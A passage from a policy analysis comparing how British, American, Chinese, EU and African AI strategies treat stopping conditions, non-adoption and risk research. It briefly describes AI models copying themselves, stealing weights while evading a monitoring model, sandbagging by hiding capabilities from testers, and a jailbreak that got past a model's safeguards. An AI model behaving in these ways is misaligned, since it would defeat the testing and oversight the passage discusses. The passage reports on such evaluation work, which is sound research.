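Some British parliamentarians have asked for firmer rules on AI. Fortune (2026) describes a campaign on artificial general intelligence led by Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, with the pressure group ControlAI. The Labour MP Alex Sobel writes that more than 125 parliamentarians support binding regulation of the most powerful AI. He also wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The campaign suggests that ministers have not followed through on the legislation they spoke of in 2024.

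The closest things Britain has to a stopping condition are therefore company promises it helped arrange and a treaty it has signed but not ratified, both outside its AI strategies.

### Separate documents in China

China's development plans treat the spread of AI as a goal. The 2017 plan aims for world leadership by 2030, though it also instructs officials to minimise risks and keep AI safe and controllable. Like Canada's strategy, the "AI Plus" policy that China's cabinet published in August 2025 sets adoption targets. It calls for the use of AI agents and intelligent devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

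Chinese officials describe the severe risks mainly in a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee first published in September 2024. The first version warns that AI might in future acquire resources on its own, copy itself and try to seize control from humans. It also covers the misuse of AI to make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The second version, from September 2025, makes preventing loss of control a guiding principle. The framework is more explicit on this subject than the American Action Plan of the same year.

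The framework is technical guidance, so companies can legally ignore it, and it sets no test result that would require a company to stop training. China's power to stop a service comes from its 2023 rules on generative AI. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment, and regulators can order a company to suspend a service if it commits a serious violation or refuses to correct one. American officials lack this power. But Chinese regulators can use it only when a company breaks the rules, many of which concern content, and a model could obey all the content rules while becoming harder to control.

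Chinese leaders have also spoken about control in general terms. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for AI always to remain under human control. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's leadership that China needed early-warning and emergency-response systems for AI. The foreign ministry's dismissal of slowdown calls as "fearmongering" is in some tension with these statements but doesn't contradict them, since a government can want firm control over the systems inside its borders and still refuse any limit on how fast its companies develop new ones.

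### How the instruments compare

The following table sets these instruments beside the American ones. A dash means that the instrument has no such term.

| Instrument | Trigger | Required action | Who decides | Terms for restarting | Force | Does it require risk analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Act, banned uses | Use is on the list | Do not sell or use | Regulators and courts | Safeguards, for some image systems | Law | Yearly review of the list |
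| EU Act, Article 93 | Withdrawal is "necessary and appropriate" | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model | European Commission | — | Law | Yes, by developers under Article 55 |
| EU code of practice | Risk is unacceptable | Do not proceed | Developer | New assessment finds risk acceptable | Voluntary | Yes, in detail |
| Council of Europe treaty | Use conflicts with rights, democracy or rule of law | Assess need for a moratorium or ban | Each government | — | Treaty, not in force | Yes, including of a moratorium |
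| Seoul commitments | Risk stays above threshold | Do not develop or deploy | Company | Safeguards bring risk below threshold | Voluntary | Yes |
| UK strategies, 2021 and 2025 | — | — | — | — | Policy | No, but they promise or recommend research |
| China's safety framework | — | Keep systems under human control | Developers and users | — | Guidance | Recommended |
| China's 2023 rules | Serious or uncorrected violation | Suspend the service | Regulators | Correct the violation | Law | For some services |
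| US reports, 2016 and 2021 | — | — | — | — | Advice | No, but they recommend research |
| US order, 2023 | 10²⁶ operations | Report to government | — | — | Repealed | Reports of safety tests |
| US rules on agencies' own AI | Safeguards are missing | Stop using the system | Agencies | Meet the safeguards | Binding on agencies | Yes, for important uses |
| US Action Plan, 2025 | — | — | — | — | Policy | No, but it recommends testing |
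| US order, June 2026 | Secret hacking threshold | Early access, if the developer agrees | NSA director | — | Voluntary for companies | Cyber tests only |
| US accord, September 2026 | — | Fix problems | Company boards | — | Voluntary | Yes, by companies and auditors |

Several governments have committed to restricting AI, but the binding commitments apply to sales or uses. Only the Seoul promise and the EU code extend to development, and both are voluntary. Each condition covers a single model or kind of use. None of the instruments specifies what should happen if every model stays below its threshold while AI as a whole advances faster than governments can cope with, which is the situation most advocates of a pause have in mind.

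The strongest conditions for restricting or stopping AI are all found outside national AI strategies. Reading the strategies alone could therefore be misleading, as France and Germany show. Bareis and Katzenbach found the inevitability assumption in both countries' documents from 2017 to 2020, yet both governments later helped write a law that bans some uses of AI and allows models to be removed from the market. The assumption evidently did not stop either country from accepting limits on what companies may sell, but it may help explain why those limits mostly do not apply to development.

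### Do conditions lead to more study of risk?

Setting conditions for restricting or stopping AI probably influences which risks get studied. A government or company that promises to stop above a certain level of risk has to find out where that level is, while a strategy that only praises "responsible AI" creates no such need. The EU code requires signatories to test their models, build scenarios and estimate probabilities, and the Commission has recruited scientists to check the results.

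The evidence so far doesn't show that these conditions were necessary for severe risks to be studied. Britain set up a large government institute to study such risks without adopting any stopping conditions. American officials put loss of control on a research agenda in 2016, when they had no plan to restrict anything. At Seoul, the companies adopted a condition partly because researchers had already persuaded them that severe risks were possible, so some of the study came before the condition.

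Confounding is possible here too, because a country already worried about AI is more likely both to pass a law with conditions and to fund research on risk. Accidents can also prompt both new rules and more research. Behrens and Özcan point out that the United States introduced safety rules for federal dams in 1978, after several major failures, including the Teton Dam's collapse in 1976. Such a disaster would have drawn more engineers to dam safety even without the new rules.

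Researchers could use the EU's computing threshold to separate the two explanations. A model trained with slightly more than 10²⁵ operations is probably about as dangerous as one trained with slightly less, and its developer is probably about as worried, but the developer of the larger model has a legal duty to assess its risks. In a hypothetical example, if developers tested for loss of control in 30% of models just below the threshold and 80% of models just above it, the difference of 50 percentage points would be a fair estimate of how much the duty increased testing.

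The comparison would mislead if careless developers deliberately kept their models below the threshold to avoid the duty. It is also limited because few models fall close to the threshold, and a large company may test all its models in the same way. The EU's postponed high-risk rules provide another test, because the reasons for the delay had little to do with the level of concern about risk. If companies that make recruitment software cut their spending on risk assessment after the delay, while similar companies not covered by the rules did not, the deadline must have prompted some of that spending.

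Conditions for restricting or stopping AI also influence which risks people study. The EU code requires developers to define their risk tiers by measurable model capabilities. This favours research on whether a model can write malicious software or explain a laboratory procedure. It encourages less research on dangers that build up slowly across many systems, such as people handing over decisions until they can't easily take them back, because no single test result would mark the point at which to stop.

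A condition can even discourage study, because a company that has promised to halt above a threshold has a financial reason to test gently or to avoid tests that might show its model has crossed it. Samwald and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the best available testing methods and giving outside evaluators free access to models on the market. A developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow its disclosure rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings for no more than 30 business days. The American order of June 2026 has no such protections, so a developer can avoid finding out whether its model crosses the government's hacking threshold by not asking.

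## Whether strategies consider not adopting AI

Laws with stopping conditions mostly deal with AI that a company has already built. A ministry, school or hospital can also decide at the outset that it would do a job better without AI. To decide well, officials need a scenario without AI to compare with the adoption plan.

### What a serious scenario would contain

A non-adoption scenario has to specify a sector and a task for its effects to be estimated. An economist could estimate what would happen if benefit offices did not use AI to choose which applications to investigate, but nobody can estimate the effects of "Britain without AI".

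A strategy that considers not adopting AI also has to specify what the public office would do instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system would cost €1 million a year and prevent €3 million in wrong payments. Compared with doing nothing, it would save the public €2 million a year. But if the office could spend the same €1 million on extra caseworkers who would prevent €3.5 million in wrong payments, hiring them would save €500,000 more than buying the system. Comparing AI with doing nothing tends to favour AI, because most spending achieves something.

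Totals can hide who gains and who loses. If the caseworkers wrongly investigated 600 honest applicants a year and the AI system only 300, hiring caseworkers would benefit the treasury but put 300 more honest people a year through a needless investigation. The office would have to decide whether sparing them was worth €500,000, or about €1,700 per person.

Finally, the scenario needs a date or event for reviewing the choice. AI is getting cheaper and better, so a refusal that made sense in 2024 may be a mistake in 2027. A decision to adopt also needs a review before the staff who used to do the work have left and the office can no longer reverse it.

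### "Failure to adopt AI"

Strategies usually mention non-adoption as a warning. In the published summary of its 2018 AI strategy, for example, the US Department of Defense wrote that "the costs of not implementing this strategy are clear". Bareis and Katzenbach quote the summary's line about legacy systems, but besides outdated defences the department also predicted weaker ties between allies, less access to markets and so a lower standard of living, and growing challenges to free societies.

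The passage gives no dates, probabilities or amounts. It also treats adoption as a single decision, although the department expected AI to affect everything from combat operations to recruiting and healthcare. The Chinese and Russian investment in military AI that the department cited is a good reason to think that refusing some battlefield uses would be harmful, but it gives little indication of how harmful it would be to recruit soldiers without AI.

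The department had some of the material for a fairer comparison. Elsewhere in the summary, it planned to identify "appropriate use cases" and test them in pilots, and it acknowledged that new technology can bring "new forms of brittleness and error" to complex work. For each use, it could have weighed those errors against the losses from not adopting AI.

In a January memorandum, the secretary of war told senior leaders that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The memorandum doesn't estimate either risk or define "alignment", which could mean making AI act as people intend or getting different offices to agree.

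The secretary also ordered a funding review of military exercises that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI", which gives commanders a financial reason to stop running them. Finding out whether a unit fights better with AI requires comparing it with a unit that trains without it. The secretary asked for measures of AI's effect on missions as well as how much people use it, but the effect is hard to measure without that comparison.

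### What China's targets count

When a strategy sets an adoption target, a decision not to adopt AI counts as falling short of it. China's "AI Plus" policy, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), sets targets of 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 for the "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices. The government expects China to have fully entered a new stage as an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035.

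It is unclear what the percentages measure. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan says he asked several people, including Chinese specialists in law or policy, whether the targets covered the plan's six priority fields or the whole economy, and got different answers. He considers the targets "more gestural than actual". The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* also notes that the government gave no guidance on how to measure the targets.

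The choice of measure could greatly change the adoption rate. If 75 of 100 equally large firms each used an AI agent for a tenth of their work, the rate would be 75% of firms but 7.5% of the work done across all 100. The smart devices include phones, computers and cars with AI built in, so a person might count as an adopter after replacing a broken phone.

Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) reports an official figure of over 80% for AI's penetration of key industries. This suggests that adoption has spread further than Sheehan expected when he called China's targets "borderline impossible". It doesn't show that China has met its 2027 target early, because that target is for devices and agents.

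China's State Council tells local governments to adapt its AI policy to their own conditions, so a city might be able to go slowly or skip an unsuitable use. The Council also warns of opaque models, hallucinations (false outputs that look plausible) and bias, and it wants government offices to adopt AI in a "safe, steady, and orderly fashion". But the policy gives no person, firm or city an explicit right to decline to use AI. Sheehan explains that officials who respond to such policies can expect better performance marks and faster promotion, which gives them little reason to study whether to refuse AI. Many local governments are short of cash, so some may go without AI because they can't afford it.

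One sentence in the policy might require officials to study a risk of adopting AI, depending on the translation. In Sheehan's version, they should strengthen "employment risk assessments of AI applications", which means studying how AI threatens jobs. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates the phrase as "the application of AI in employment risk assessment", which means using AI to study threats to jobs. Sheehan had also heard rumours that China's economic planning agency had commissioned a major study of unemployment caused by AI. Taxi drivers in Wuhan had already protested against robotaxis.

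The State Council also calls for AI "social experiments". These could provide the evidence needed for a non-adoption scenario if researchers included some towns or offices that did not use AI.

### Thirteen African strategies

Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, said in 2026 that "our slumber worries me more than AI". Osaremen Iluobe and Kisso Selvan quote him at the start of *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, their July 2026 study of how African governments present AI. They examined national strategies and policy frameworks from the thirteen countries in the table below, along with the African Union's continental strategy. They write "twelve countries" in one place, but they list and rate thirteen. They also collected 35 speeches, press releases and public statements that the African Union and ten countries issued from 2023 to 2026. One of those ten countries, Uganda, is not in the table.

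The researchers read every document in full and rated it by hand, because they had too few texts for statistical topic models. They called a strategy's tone enthusiastic if the strategy presented AI as an opportunity, instrumental if it treated AI as a development tool that needs management, and cautious if it treated AI as something that requires restraint. They also rated how strongly each strategy emphasised development, how prominent safety and risk were, and how specific its plans for implementation and enforcement were.

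| Tone of strategy | High or medium-high attention to safety | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | Ghana | — | Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Senegal |
| Instrumental | Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, African Union | — | Benin, Mauritania, Zambia |
| Cautious | Morocco | South Africa | — |

All fourteen documents got the top rating for emphasis on development. Attention to safety was uneven, and six of the thirteen countries rated low. When governments discussed safety, they mostly meant near-term problems such as disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and job losses. They said little about the concentration of power, the erosion of democracy, dependence on foreign technology or the dangers of more capable AI. Kenya was a partial exception because its strategy discusses the power of technology platforms and "data colonialism". Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing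 risks.

Leaders' speeches did not always match the strategies. Ethiopia's strategy rated medium-high on safety but its speeches rated low, a difference that a survey of strategies alone would have missed. The researchers classed Ethiopia as a "development champion", along with Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda. Kenya, Morocco and South Africa put more weight on governance, while Ghana, Nigeria and Rwanda combined development and governance.

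The study's explanation is that governments want to catch up with richer countries, which fits the emphasis on development in every strategy. But a motive that every government shares can't explain why Nigeria's strategy rated high on safety and Egypt's rated low. Tone predicts the difference somewhat better, since three of the four enthusiastic strategies rated low on safety and neither of the two cautious ones did. However, the same people rated both tone and safety, and a strategy that discusses risk at length is likely to sound cautious.

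The researchers consider whether safety is a luxury for governments that have already met basic needs. They accept that this explains part of the pattern, but point out that disinformation and misuse of surveillance are already harming Africans. They add that large technology companies influence which issues governments prioritize. They also suggest that near-term harms get more attention because they have identifiable victims and fit existing regulations.

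The two strategies categorised as cautious, Morocco's and South Africa's, come closest to considering non-adoption, but both also heavily emphasise development. Both countries evidently want to use AI carefully, which is different from asking whether some services would do better without it.

### Whether importers can refuse

African countries mostly import advanced AI. The study cites a figure of less than 0.5% for the continent's share of global production of machine learning and large language models, and describes AI as "arriving regardless" through foreign investment and general-purpose tools. That description is convincing for a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone, but much less so for a system that a welfare ministry has to choose, pay for and install.

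Discussions of countries that import AI often focus on which supplier to use. The United States Studies Centre says Australia will have to decide which Chinese technology to allow and will need American or other trusted equipment for critical infrastructure. Its analysts write that there is "no escaping being wedged between China and the United States". Australia could still ask whether it needs a particular system at all.

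Refusing a supplier can be part of a plan to adopt more AI. The Centre reports that the Chinese government told ByteDance and Alibaba not to buy Nvidia's chips, as part of an effort to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers.

A small country that refuses a product gives the company little reason to change it, but a group of countries might have enough customers to bargain. In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues found that the prospects for common AI rules in Latin America are limited because the region lacks a shared framework, has scarce resources and depends on foreign technology firms. A joint refusal to adopt a product would face the same obstacles.

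Importers also need evidence about how a product works in their own conditions. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* cites research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African settings, where infrastructure and languages differ. A ministry that can't run its own tests has to either trust the seller or refuse the product without knowing what it is giving up.

### What public bodies studied before refusing

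Some public bodies in rich countries have refused AI for particular tasks. New York State imposed a moratorium on most biometric identification technology in schools and required a report on twelve topics before the education commissioner could allow it. The report came out in August 2023, and the following month the commissioner banned schools from buying or using facial recognition (New York State Education Department, 2023).

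The commissioner weighed specific harms against specific benefits. The report cited studies suggesting that facial recognition produces more false matches for people of colour, women, children and some other groups, and it noted that schools could use the technology without parents' consent. The commissioner found little information about real cases in which the technology had helped to prevent violence. The temporary refusal gave officials time to study the question, and the lack of evidence for the benefits counted against adoption.

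The ban covered facial recognition but not all biometric tools. NYSSBA's *Amid moratorium, state issues report on use of biometrics in school settings* (2023) explains that the state's report described other tools, such as digital fingerprinting, as potentially less risky because they would be harder for schools to use without people's knowledge. The commissioner let schools decide whether to use these tools, after considering privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. Her order doesn't compare facial recognition with other ways to keep pupils safe, and it sets no date for reviewing the ban.

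Amsterdam decided against using Smart Check only after testing it on real welfare applications. The system used 15 pieces of data to flag applications for investigation. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, the city assessed the system's effects on privacy and human rights and compared its choices with those of staff. The city then ran a pilot from April to July 2023, in which employees checked every flag and made the final decisions. Internal documents obtained by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, show that the city wanted the system to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform caseworkers.

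Paul de Koning, who managed Amsterdam's pilot, believed the promising early results had vindicated the city's approach, according to the Pulitzer Center. But some biases, including one against women, remained when the city used the system on real applicants, and the city scrapped the project, the Rainforest Journalism Fund reports. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates that decision to autumn 2024. Amsterdam could recognise failure even after years of work because it had defined success in advance and had a human baseline.

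Most public bodies learn less before they start using a system. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 automated decision systems that governments in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. Some were simpler than what people now call AI. Governments stopped 31 of them after putting them into use, 9 after a pilot and 3 during development. The other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that seemed to come before any use, though Redden and colleagues warn that some police forces may already have tried facial recognition.

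A decision could have several causes. Doubts about effectiveness contributed to 31 of the decisions, criticism or protest by civil society to 26, investigations by journalists to 24, legal action to 19 and critical government reviews to only 12. Much of the pressure therefore came from outside government, often after people had already been subject to the systems. The sample includes only cancelled systems that the researchers could find, so it can't show how often governments refuse AI.

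A legal right to a human decision lets individuals refuse AI that their government has adopted. The EU's data protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to face important decisions made solely by automated means. That right would probably not have helped applicants in Amsterdam, where staff made every decision. A right to an offline service would go further by requiring government offices to keep a staffed alternative open. This costs money, but it would let offices keep comparing the staffed service with the automated one.

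### Where refusal costs the most

Not adopting AI can do great harm where people would otherwise have no service at all. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* finds some evidence that AI could help African countries leapfrog older stages of development in healthcare, farming and finance, much as mobile phones did in telecommunications. It also quotes the Nigerian investor Tony Elumelu, who said that Africa "should not even talk about AI" when people lack electricity. Elumelu names an alternative, electricity, that a finance ministry could compare with spending on AI.

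The same AI tool can be worth adopting in one place and refusing in another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tool screens 100 people who have a disease. It finds 85 if it works as well as it did where its makers tested it, and only 20 if it does not. City doctors already find 90, so replacing them with the tool would be a mistake either way. In a rural district with no doctor, the money for the tool could instead pay for a visiting nurse who finds 40. If *q* is the probability that the tool works there, it finds an average of 20 + 65*q* people, which is more than the nurse finds if *q* is above about 31%. A health ministry with serious doubts about the tool could therefore still be right to adopt it in that district.

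A full comparison would also include the number of false alarms and whether patients could get treatment after a diagnosis. A trial in one district might settle whether the tool works before the ministry buys it for the whole country.

An even-handed strategy would apply the same rules to adopting AI and refusing it. If it counted the benefits of adoption up to 2035, it would also count job losses and dependence on suppliers over that period. It would require proof of benefit before buying a system if it required proof of harm before refusing one. It would also consider national competitiveness separately from the case for using AI in each public service, since a country can help its exporters use AI and still keep it out of its welfare offices.

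The comparison should include the faults of the human alternative. Before the pilot, Amsterdam's analysis found that Smart Check treated groups more equally than staff did on almost every sensitive characteristic. The pilot showed that the system was still biased, but dropping it left staff, who were also biased, to choose whom to investigate.

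## Whether strategies change which risks are studied

The wording of a strategy affects research only if someone turns it into instructions, budgets and projects. Britain and the United States are good test cases because both announced public institutes for testing advanced AI in November 2023 and removed "safety" from the institutes' names in 2025. If belief in AI's inevitability displaces research on catastrophic risks, that research should have shrunk as the two governments put more weight on growth and winning the AI race.

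### The British institute's first mandate

The institute's founding paper was *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT). In the foreword, the minister, Michelle Donelan, wrote that AI is "not a natural phenomenon that is happening to us" but something people made and can direct. The institute would test whether models could help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and whether anyone could break their safeguards. It would study models' effects on society, including privacy, democracy and discrimination. It would also check models for abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving their operators or copying themselves.

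Donelan's foreword rejects technological determinism outright, yet neither the test areas nor the paper's examples of future research included a pause. A government can therefore leave a pause out of its research plans without claiming that AI is inevitable. The institute was not a regulator, would not certify any model as safe and would have no responsibility for release decisions. Its mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid advances, which presents those advances as something to anticipate. One planned project came fairly close to the subject of a pause, since the institute might develop ways to verify that companies were complying with AI rules in Britain or abroad.

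In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute limited its first tests to significant, plausible risks for which it had expertise or could find a partner. It couldn't test every model, so it chose those it thought most likely to be dangerous. By October 2024 the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, gave manipulation and unsafe advice as its examples of societal impacts. It did not list bias, which ministers formally dropped four months later.

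### What changed with the name

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name in Munich in February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he described a pace of progress that "shows no signs of slowing down". This contrasts clearly with Donelan's foreword, although Kyle was describing a trend and did not say that nobody could change it.

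The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and the production of child abuse images. The institute would also work with the defence ministry's scientists, and would no longer study bias or freedom of speech. Ministers hoped these changes would raise public confidence in AI and so increase its use. The 2023 paper had already argued that safer AI would lead to more adoption.

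Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that some specialists disagreed and saw a turn from safety towards national security. Kyle (2025) explained in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a fund for new tools against discrimination and its work on AI assurance. Moving this work was still a loss, because a fund for tools is a weak substitute for scientists who can test models before release.

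In the same letter, Kyle warned that danger might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them, and that the country must not ignore this. Although he saw no sign of a slowdown, he was also defending research on loss of control.

### How the British institute studies loss of control

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* lists six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems (which includes loss of control), societal resilience and human influence. The institute's researchers borrow methods from nuclear power and aviation, such as fault tree analysis, which starts with an accident and works backwards through everything that would have to go wrong to cause it. They then break each dangerous ability into smaller skills and write a test for each skill.

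One set of 50 tests measures whether a model could copy itself across the internet. One of these tests gives the model a legitimate job and checks whether it can also steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) while a second model watches for suspicious behaviour.

The institute also studies sandbagging, in which a model deliberately hides what it can do or would do. The model might recognise that it is being tested, or wait until a date when testing would be over. It might also misbehave too rarely for a short test to catch. If a model did something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 90% chance of missing it.

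This is serious work on catastrophic risk. In a post about the agenda, the AI Security Institute's alignment team wrote that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI". The institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes that gap as growing fast.

The research on societal resilience was new in 2025. It covers overreliance on AI, job losses, unstable markets and the use of AI in critical infrastructure. The researchers plan to focus on settings where people encounter AI without being able to control or consent to it. Studying a non-adoption scenario would require much of the same data. But the agenda assumes widespread use of AI and aims to make Britain "prepared for, and resilient to" it. It includes no plan to compare Britain with a country that used less AI.

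DSIT planned to cut spending on the AI Security Institute by 9%, from £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year to £60 million in each of the next four. Outside partners also contributed to the institute's £27 million fund for alignment research. By February 2026, the institute and its partners had chosen 60 projects to share the fund, an average of at most £450,000 each.

In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the institute spent that evenly over three years from April 2027, its annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million. At the time of the announcement, it had more than 100 technical staff and had published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first analysis of trends across the models it had tested since 2023.

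### What changed in the American institute

Wired reported in March 2025 that the American institute had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of outside partner scientists, and had asked them instead to work on reducing "ideological bias". In June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation.

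Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It would also compare American and foreign AI, look for back doors and other hidden malicious behaviour in rivals' systems, and resist foreign regulation that he considered burdensome. He did not mention hidden behaviour in American models or loss of control. A month later, the Action Plan partly addressed loss of control by giving the centre a role in research on controlling AI systems.

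The centre still relied on companies to give it access voluntarily. Its predecessor had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and later that year it and the British institute tested a model from each company. Those tests covered biology, hacking and software development, so the focus on security predated the name change.

The published work shows the influence of the race more clearly. In September 2025 the centre compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. This is useful safety evidence, but the study was designed to show whose models were better. A government worried mainly about loss of control would probably have started with the most capable models, wherever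 they came from.

| | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| Gained | Criminal misuse, societal resilience, closer ties with defence | Comparisons with rivals' models, opposition to foreign regulation |
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | Fairness and "responsible AI" among partners' expected skills |
| Kept | Cyber, dual-use science, loss of control, human influence | Cyber and biological tests, voluntary agreements with companies |

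Under the June 2026 order, the National Security Agency, not the centre, decides which models cross the government's hacking threshold. The tests are classified, so even as government testing grows, it could produce very little that other scientists can read.

### What 272 experts were worried about

A survey of experts can serve as a rough standard for judging these agendas. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists about 24 risks in late 2025. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own answers. Participants rated only the risks they had expertise in, estimating the probability of each level of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years.

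"Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm of a similar scale, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. If governments and companies carried on as they were, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level. With "pragmatic and cost-effective" precautions, they still put five risks above 10%, and gave all 24 at least a 5% chance.

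These figures are averages of opinion, and they look more alarming than they might otherwise because the survey counts a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. They also warn that the 18 figures do not imply a high chance of at least one catastrophe, because the survey did not ask about that and the outcomes are probably correlated. The survey is better evidence of which risks experts take seriously than of how likely each risk is.

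The next table compares some of the experts' answers with the British research agenda and the American centre's 2025 mandate.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe on current path | With precautions | UK institute | US centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | Tests several kinds | Cyber, biological, chemical |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | Tests both | Tests both |
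| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | Not named | Not named |
| AI misalignment | About 17% | 9% | Tests deception, self-copying and evasion of oversight | Not named in mandate |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | Not named | Assesses international competition |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | Partly, through studies of persuasion | Foreign influence only |
| Environmental harm | Over 10% | 12% | Not named | Not named |
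| Inequality and unemployment | Over 10% | 11% | Tracks effects on jobs | Not named |

Both institutes test the dangers that experts rated highest, and the British one also covers misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. They mostly do not study risks that no single model causes. A laboratory can give a model a hacking task and score the result, but no such task would show whether AI is concentrating wealth in a few companies. Other public bodies, such as competition authorities and environment ministries, may study these subjects, and Britain's October package included £10 million a year for research on how AI will change jobs.

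The survey risk most relevant to the argument about inevitability is "competitive dynamics", in which companies or states race to develop AI and release unsafe systems as a result. Experts gave it almost the same severity score as dangerous capabilities and weapons. They thought precautions would cut its chance of causing a catastrophe by nearly three-fifths, compared with a little over two-fifths for dangerous capabilities. The exact fractions are not very meaningful, because the experts may have imagined different precautions, but the experts evidently regarded the race as a danger that governments could reduce.

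American strategy treats the AI race as a given. The centre's job is to measure who is ahead, which is different from studying how the race causes accidents and how to slow it. The inevitability assumption explains this gap better than any other gap in the survey, since officials have little reason to study how to slow a race they consider inevitable.

Neither of the survey's two futures includes a pause or a sector that does without AI. Saeri and colleagues were free to choose their scenarios, and they criticise the competitive pressure on companies, so belief in a race can't easily explain the omission. Researchers may leave out a pause because it seems remote, or because participants would disagree about what it involved.

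### Public money for studying a pause

Public spending on a pause is hard to total because relevant work can appear under other headings. Research on locating chips, for instance, may be part of a programme on export controls. The main purposes of Britain's October package are at least clear. The Treasury listed four investments under the heading of AI security.

| Investment | Amount | Share of the four |
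|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity laboratory, surveillance and medical countermeasures | £165 million | 40% |
| AI Security Institute | £120 million | 29% |
| Centre for finding cyber vulnerabilities | £70 million | 17% |
| AI for cyber defence | £60 million | 14% |

None of these investments is for studying a pause. About 71% of the £415 million is for detecting attacks or biological threats and defending against them. The institute's share pays for testing, research and technical standards, some of which could be useful in a pause. Its six published risk areas don't include how to halt AI development, though the institute says it can't publish all its research objectives.

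Indirect evidence suggests that governments had not spent enough on verification by the summer of 2026. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed that July by employees of the AI companies whose computers inspectors would have to check, states that the world lacked both the technical and the governance tools to pace progress across the leading developers. It mentions existing work on monitoring the release of new models, but a government can watch releases and still miss a training run that a company never announces. Finding hidden runs would require specialists in chips, electricity and data centres as well as people who can test a finished model.

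The economic cost of a pause should be easier to study, since Britain already funds research on AI's effects on work. Economists could rerun the same forecasts with AI arriving later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that new AI would add £10 billion to national output in its first year, £20 billion in its second, and so on up to £50 billion in its fifth, for a total of £150 billion. A one-year pause would delay each gain by a year and reduce the total over the same five years to £100 billion, so it would cost £50 billion. The cost would be lower if businesses could keep finding new uses for existing models during the pause.

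If ministers rejected a pause after seeing such an estimate, they would have a reason that others could check. The study would cost very little compared with £415 million.

### Mythos and the limits of a scare

The arrival of Claude Mythos is the closest thing to an experiment on what changes the American agenda. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to the model because of its hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group, found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though its practical advantage in finding them was less clear. By June President Trump had signed an order asking developers to show the government such models early.

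The change in April was that a company had built a model that could do a great deal of damage. The president and his commitment to winning the race stayed the same, and the Action Plan had already, in July 2025, recommended testing models for hacking ability. TechTarget calls the order one of the most significant American actions on AI so far, and says it took a cybersecurity scare to produce it.

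The government therefore acted because of Mythos. It did not do more partly because of the race, since Trump had rejected a stronger draft for fear of losing America's lead. The order he signed covered only hacking, the danger that had just been in the news, even though the survey put biological and chemical weapons in the same category as cyberattacks.

This suggests that a scare can lead to more study of a severe risk even under a government determined to race. But relying on scares is a poor way to set a research agenda. Officials can learn that a model is able to hack without suffering a disaster. They might get a similar warning about loss of control, or they might not be convinced of the risk until it causes a disaster.

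### Other reasons for the same pattern

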